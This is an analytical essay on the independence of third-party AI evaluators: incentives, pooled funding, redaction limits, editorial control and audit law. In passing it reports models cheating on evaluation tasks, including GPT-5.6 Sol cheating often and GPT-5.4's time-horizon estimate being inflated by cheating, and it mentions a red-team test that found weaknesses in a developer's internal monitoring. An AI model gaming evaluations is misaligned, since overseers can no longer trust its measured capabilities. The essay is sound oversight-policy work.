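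When a company pays an evaluator roughly what an assessment costs, the evaluator has a fairly weak incentive to please the company. Suppose an evaluator charges $1 million for an assessment that costs it $900,000. If its staff had other work to do, losing the client would reduce its profit by $100,000, or by nothing if it had charged only its costs. It could also look for another client or a donor to replace the lost income.

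METR now uses released models for free, but it could pay for them with its donors' money, since developers sell them to the public. Only the developer can provide an unreleased model or its own internal records, so METR couldn't buy these elsewhere, even with $71 million. A developer that controls access can therefore have more influence over an evaluator than a client that pays a fee.

Access also gives an evaluator more reason to be honest than a fee does. An evaluator that suppressed its findings could still spend its fee on anything. But access is valuable to an evaluator like METR mainly because it lets it find things out and tell people about them, so suppressing its findings would lose it much of that value. The evaluator's temptation is to withhold a little now so that it can learn something more important later. That may sometimes be the right decision, but readers can't tell when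 an evaluator has made it.

METR's harsh reports do not seem to have reduced its access so far, although they should have if developers used access as a reward. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May 2026, yet it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release in September and had six staff inside the company in October. Also in October, it published a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, two months after its unflattering report on the Hugging Face attack. For that test, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses and found several new ones.

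This is evidence against the simple theory that developers shut out their critics, but it comes from only two developers and one well-known evaluator. Excluding METR after a critical report would have been embarrassing, and a smaller evaluator might have less protection. Fear of losing access can also influence an evaluator that never loses it. METR admitted that worries about future access affected its judgement calls in August, even though OpenAI had invited its team back twice during the investigation.

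Donors can also bias an evaluator. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found preliminary evidence that ratings are biased towards what the paying investor wants. Many funders of AI evaluations worry about AI risk, so a similar bias could make reports more alarming. In the credit ratings, the bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors of its own who might scrutinise the rating. Letting a developer comment on a draft could similarly limit alarmism without giving the developer a veto.

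A donor's other investments might matter too. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied two shareholders who together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. Compared with S&P, Moody's gave more favourable ratings to companies in which those shareholders had important investments. A rule against donations from AI companies' employees wouldn't cover this kind of tie, so an evaluator would also need to know whether its large donors owned shares in the companies it tests.

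### Pooled funds and assigned evaluators

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. The paper compares the plan to the origins of TÜV, the German inspection system. After a steam boiler killed someone at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers.

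A fund of this kind would adopt two parts of the Gujarat experiment by paying evaluators from a central pool and not letting the inspected company choose them. Much would depend on who ran it. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned the auditors, and the plants had no say. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, but they suggest that the industry's own Frontier Model Forum provide the first money. If developers jointly influenced the fund's choices, evaluators would still have a reason to seem reasonable to developers as a group.

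The plan would also rotate evaluators so that none worked with the same company for too long. Gujarat's old system also rotated its auditors, and they still reported false figures. An auditor who must leave a plant after three years can still win business from other plants by being lenient. Rotating AI evaluators would have another drawback, because it takes time to learn how a developer's systems work and few organisations have the skills to evaluate them.

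The proposal most clearly lacks the Gujarat experiment's repeat readings. Suppose a second team repeated each of an evaluator's tests with a probability of 20%. An evaluator that falsified five results would face a 67% chance that the team repeated at least one of those tests (1 − 0.8^5), compared with 20% if it falsified only one. The second team would need access to the same version of the model and the same safeguards.

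Repeat tests would work best for measured capabilities, which most resemble pollution readings. Two honest teams might judge the risk of a catastrophe differently. Gujarat's bonus scheme allowed for honest differences by averaging over many readings, so chance errors tended to cancel out while consistent leniency showed up. With only a handful of risk assessments each year, it could take a long time to tell a lenient AI evaluator from an unlucky one.

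Liability might do more than competition or reputation. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, a 2011 experiment with 936 participants, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter varied the rules of a market in which only the seller knew what a buyer needed. Making sellers liable for inadequate treatment helped a great deal. Letting buyers verify which treatment they had received helped little at best, and reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but it didn't make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable.

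Edelman suggested that companies issuing privacy seals should pay for their worst mistakes if they had been negligent. An AI evaluator could likewise be liable for skipping tests that it claimed to have run. Liability is much less useful for a wrong judgement about catastrophic risk, because the damage could far exceed what any evaluator could pay. The threat of lawsuits might also make evaluators unwilling to give any judgement, which would leave readers with less information than they have now.

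A fund that chooses an evaluator can't make a developer give that evaluator access. In Gujarat, the regulator could close plants and cut off their water and electricity if they didn't submit an audit. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require annual audits, which will give developers a legal reason to admit auditors. But Gujarat's old system also required annual audits by law, and plants complied by hiring auditors who would report what the plants wanted.

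## Contract terms that protect findings while keeping secrets

Even when a law requires an audit and a common fund chooses the auditor, the evaluator still works under an agreement with the developer, and that agreement largely determines what the public gets to read. Developers can reasonably want to protect some secrets. A good agreement would let them remove those secrets from a report and as little else as possible.

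### What the developer can remove

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 set almost no limit on what OpenAI can stop an evaluator from publishing. They require written approval for publication and make the agreement's own terms confidential, so an evaluator would need OpenAI's permission even to tell readers that OpenAI had a right of approval. OpenAI has allowed this at least twice, since METR described the arrangement in its reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the wording lets OpenAI refuse.

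A contract can limit redactions to a closed list of categories. The evaluator can publish everything else, so the developer has to match each cut to a category on the list.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to hosting outside evaluators with ongoing access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) summarises the proposed limits on redaction. The company could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

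"Commercially sensitive" is the weak point in this list. Almost any bad finding about a product could cost the company sales, so a company lawyer could argue that it qualifies. The ban on removing unfavourable findings should prevent this, but it depends on the company's motive, which an evaluator can rarely prove. The list can also permit very heavy redaction. When Anthropic removed most of METR's key evidence in November 2026, it said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. That reason would probably have been acceptable under Amodei's limits too.

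A contract could instead make redaction depend on what somebody could do with the passage. Details of a training method might help a competitor build a better model, and a description of a gap in monitoring might help an attacker. METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than other public models would help neither, even if it put off many customers. Some cases would still be hard, such as a measurement of how much AI speeds up a company's research. It might reveal to competitors which methods to copy, but the public needs it to judge the risk.

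SecureBio helped write AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, and has published an account of how it meets each part. It withholds only protected intellectual property and information that could help someone cause biological harm. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they may not redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding.

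SecureBio also decides what is too dangerous to publish by checking whether the material appears in BioTIER, an existing refusal set, or by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. There is no similar outside reference for trade secrets, so a contract would need to name someone to settle disputes, such as a lawyer both sides accept. Otherwise the developer decides for itself what counts as a trade secret.

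SecureBio's practices are a public promise, though, and they don't bind a developer that hasn't signed a contract agreeing to them. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. If its agreement with OpenAI had contained the wording in OpenAI's excerpts, SecureBio could have kept control of its report only while OpenAI chose not to enforce the agreement. An evaluator that wants to keep such a promise must be willing to turn down contracts that conflict with it.

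In its May 2026 guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI deals with a different problem. It asks evaluators to describe the claim they tested, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, how they tried to get the best performance out of the model, and how they checked that the result was valid. One of its examples shows why this advice is useful. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 once METR stopped counting successes achieved by cheating, so a reader who saw only the first figure would have been badly misled.

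But all of these details are "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and the guidance doesn't say who decides whether a concern is justified or cover developers' reviews of reports. If OpenAI applied the definition in its contract excerpts, any result from an unreleased model would raise a confidentiality concern. An evaluator could therefore follow the guidance fully and still have its report blocked.

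### Control of the wording, and a deadline

A closed list limits what a developer can cut, but it doesn't stop the developer from insisting on gentler language. To prevent that, the evaluator needs editorial control. SecureBio treats this as part of the analytic autonomy that AEF-1 requires, and keeps control of its methods, its interpretation of the evidence and the writing of its public reports. According to Charnock and colleagues, when evaluators work inside a company, the AI Evaluator Forum also asks for full editorial control, disclosure of conflicts of interest and no payment that depends on the findings.

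The contract has to define "editorial control", because people use the phrase loosely. According to METR's summary of its pilot with four companies, reposted in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose "but had no editorial control". In its May 2026 review of Anthropic, METR used the same phrase for a power meant mainly for redaction. In the first sense, a company could remove most of the evidence for a conclusion and still have no editorial control over it.

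An evaluator with full editorial control may still soften its wording at the developer's request if it wants to be invited back. A contract can discourage such requests by requiring the developer to put all its comments in writing and allowing the evaluator to publish them. A company lawyer who knows that readers may see a comment will probably think harder before asking for a change unrelated to accuracy or secrets.

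A deadline for comments stops a developer from blocking a report it dislikes by putting off its response. The findings lose value each week as newer models replace the one in the report. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions. They also want evaluators who work inside companies to publish detailed reports at least every three months. If a developer took six weeks to comment on a quarterly report, nearly half of the next quarter would pass before the report came out.

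METR's experience suggests that a week or two can be enough for a developer to review a report. The companies in its pilot received the public draft a week before publication, and Anthropic had the finished versions of the May review for 11 days. Reports with more inside information might take longer to check. The evaluator must be free to publish when the review period ends, because a deadline has little effect if the developer can miss it and still delay the report.

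### How public auditors handle comments

Auditors of American government programmes have long let the people they audit review drafts without giving them a veto. Under the Government Accountability Office's *Government Auditing Standards*, often called the Yellow Book, auditors ask the responsible officials for their views on the findings, conclusions and recommendations, and include their written comments or a summary in the report. The auditors change the report if the comments are valid, and explain their reasons if they reject an objection to a finding. If the officials don't reply within a reasonable time, the auditors can publish without their comments and tell readers that they received none.

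Publishing the disagreement lets officials respond in their own words to a finding they think is unfair, so they have less need to persuade the auditors to soften it. Readers also see the response. Under these rules, they might have seen the private explanation that led METR to withdraw its criticism about Claude Opus 4.6's refusals, except for any parts that were really secret.

Federal law requires more of the Government Accountability Office itself, which audits for Congress. If an agency's comments on a draft lead the office to significantly change a finding, conclusion or recommendation, the final report must describe the change and the reason for it. An AI evaluator's redaction statement doesn't cover such changes.

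METR chose to list the criticisms it had dropped from its March 2026 review of Anthropic, but it described its changes to the Hugging Face report only in general terms. If the contract required a list of significant changes, the evaluator would not have to decide each time whether to embarrass the developer by publishing one.

Government auditors must tell readers when they have left out confidential information and why, and they can put it in a separate report for people authorized to read it. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which the public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases a regulator would get the full one. A regulator with both versions could check whether the redaction statement understated the importance of the missing passages.

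The comparison with public audit is weaker on access. The Government Accountability Office has a legal right to agencies' records and gets its money from Congress, so an agency that dislikes one audit can't decline the next, while an AI developer can. Public audit is therefore good evidence that an audited organization can correct a draft and protect its secrets without a veto over the report, but weak evidence that a private company would agree to those terms when it could refuse.

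Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Bank supervision is a good precedent for deep access but a poor one for publication, because American bank examiners' reports are confidential. Those reports still give the public some protection, because the regulator can order a bank to fix what its examiners find. An AI evaluator working by invitation can't order a fix, so publication is the main way it can put pressure on a company that ignores an alarming finding.

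### Notice that a report was blocked

A developer may insist on being able to block a report altogether. Charnock and colleagues describe a compromise, an exit clause under which the developer can block the findings but the public still learns the purpose and dates of the evaluation. They mention it as a way to persuade developers to take part, but would prefer a guarantee that developers can't block findings at all.

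Whether the compromise is worthwhile depends on how many developers would refuse to take part without it. Take the invented example of 1,000 models, 200 of them unsafe. Suppose developers would submit every model for testing if they kept a veto with public notice, but only half of them, chosen at random, if they had to accept publication:

| | Models tested | Alarming results | Unsafe models among these | What readers get |
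|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto with public notice | 1,000 | 220 | 140 | A notice that the developer blocked the findings |
| No veto | 500 | 110 | 70 | The full report |

If developers blocked only alarming reports, the veto with notice would warn readers about twice as many unsafe models. But the warnings would contain no detail, so readers couldn't tell a minor weakness from a serious one. The warnings would also be less reliable if developers sometimes blocked favorable reports to protect secrets. If removing the veto deterred only a few developers, readers would be much better off with the full reports.

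The safest time to give notice is before anyone knows the results, as Anthropic allowed for METR's March and May 2026 reviews. If notice comes only after a dispute, the developer may argue about its wording or claim that the evaluation was never finished.

The notice also has to make clear that the developer blocked the findings. Charnock and colleagues warn that saying only that a review took place could create a false sense of security, because readers may take a company's participation as a sign of good practices.

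The terms now in use or under discussion differ widely:

| Terms | What the inspected party can have removed | If it objects to the whole report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | Anything it does not approve | It can refuse approval |
| METR's terms with Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | It has no stated veto |
| SecureBio's published practices | Confidential business information, but not unfavourable results | It has no authority to hide the findings |
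| Charnock and colleagues' recommendation | Narrowly defined sensitive information | It publishes its own response |
| US government auditing standards | Nothing on its own authority | Its comments appear in the report |

### Why developers want to keep some control

Security is the developers' strongest reason for confidentiality. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends giving assessors only the information they need and protecting intellectual property such as training data and model weights. It notes that detailed information about a company's safeguards could help people get around them. Assessors should also show that they can handle sensitive material before they receive any.

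Evaluators can provide some of this protection themselves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. Only the researchers directly involved know about work on an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but a researcher could still include a trade secret in a draft without realizing it. Even an evaluator with excellent security therefore has reason to let the developer read the draft.

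Developers' other main argument is that they would be less willing to take part in evaluations without some control over what is published. Charnock and colleagues accept that the right to redact, and even more so an exit clause, could make companies more willing to take part, and that more detailed reports are riskier for companies. A company that can't control publication might also give evaluators less access, so that the public would get an uncensored report by people who had seen very little.

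Critics reply that this leaves the company in charge of its own inspection. Kalkar and colleagues write that frontier companies already largely control what evaluators assess, who tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. They add that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the independence of the new embedded evaluations.

The security argument also supports redaction much better than it supports a veto. A company can protect a trade secret by removing the sentence that contains it, whereas a veto would also let the company block sentences that contain no secrets. The difficult exception is a conclusion that is itself a secret, such as a finding that an unannounced model is far ahead of its competitors. Even then, the contract could delay publication of the finding until the company released the model or a fixed period had passed. In one of OpenAI's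 excerpts, most of the secrecy lapses after two years, which would be too long here because the company would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

The argument that developers would turn evaluators away without a veto is harder to dismiss, since nobody knows how many would. Anthropic is one counterexample, having given METR deeper access in the autumn of 2026 without keeping a stated veto. But it was under public pressure to do something of the kind, and it redacted far more heavily than before, so giving up the veto didn't produce a fuller report.

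### What the evaluator gets to see

The terms so far apply to a draft, but a developer can also influence a report by limiting what the evaluator learns. A redaction statement won't cover a record the evaluator never saw. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on access rights before the work starts, including a procedure for requesting more access. The company would grant these requests unless it had a specific reason not to, which it would have to give the evaluator. SecureBio reports which versions of a model it could test, and says so if it thinks this access was inadequate.

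Security rules can restrict a report almost as much as an editor can. Evaluators who work on company laptops and can't take copies away are less likely to leak anything. But if they can't consult their notes while writing, they may have to leave out evidence they can no longer check, or ask the company to confirm it. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine their independence. One measure they mention is escrow, in which a third party would hold sensitive notes.

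They also suggest a safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue evaluators for testing in good faith within the agreed scope or for reporting findings through the agreed process. Without it, an evaluator might soften a finding because its lawyers feared a lawsuit, even if the developer never asked for a change. The contract should also preserve evaluators' rights as whistleblowers.

A cooling-off period would make evaluators wait before taking a job with a developer they had assessed. It would have applied to the METR team member who was discussing a job with Anthropic during the October assessment. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that it would also make evaluators harder to recruit, because so few people have the skills. They think disclosing and managing conflicts of interest will probably matter more than excluding everyone who has one.

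Access also largely determines which of Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels a report reaches. The levels grade audits by how much they rely on the company's word. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

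Most of the reports described so far seem to belong at AAL-1. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol covered one model and relied on OpenAI's answers about its training and monitoring. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports covered wider questions but started from evidence Anthropic had selected. METR went inside OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but the investigation still depended on transcripts OpenAI supplied and covered a single incident.

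METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research comes closest to AAL-2. It covered the whole company, and METR had seen a good deal of internal evidence. But the levels measure how well the auditors know the company, not how much they can tell the public. A developer could provide enough access for AAL-2 and still keep a veto or redact heavily, so readers would want to know the publication terms as well as the level.

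Brundage and colleagues treat publication separately, and want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to seek a more lenient auditor, because it could no longer offer the work to whichever one accepted the weakest contract. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change, so that a company could not keep quoting a favourable report about a model or safeguard it had since altered.

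### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". This requirement is about who does the testing, so a developer could hire a qualified, independent evaluator, let it run any tests it liked, and still keep the final decision on publication under the contract.

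In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues describe these as audits for catastrophic risk assessments, which may sound broader than the clause Charnock and colleagues quote. That clause requires the developer to retain a third party for "an independent audit of compliance" with one section of the law. An auditor could truthfully report compliance with that section without judging whether the company's models were safe.

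The same section of the Illinois law requires developers to publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. If developers described these arrangements in detail, their contract terms could become public. But under the quoted wording, a developer could apparently comply by describing an arrangement in which it kept a veto. As Charnock and colleagues quote them, neither the European clause nor the Illinois clauses limit a developer's power to review a report. A regulator may be able to object to a veto based on the word "independent", but a developer could answer that the auditor had reached its conclusions freely and that only publication was restricted.

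Other American laws and bills focus on who may evaluate AI systems and how often. A Connecticut law of May 2026 set up a pilot that lets the state choose up to five expert organisations to assess AI systems against its own risk standards. The FRONTIER AI Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. Kalkar and colleagues argue more generally that such organisations should issue their findings, whether favourable or unfavourable, and document the basis for each.

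*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making embedded evaluators one of five elements of future American legislation. If such a law also specified what information could be redacted, set a deadline for comments and required each evaluation to be announced, evaluators would no longer have to negotiate these terms with companies they rely on for future invitations. They could also refuse to give a company a veto without losing the work to a competitor, because no competitor could legally offer one.
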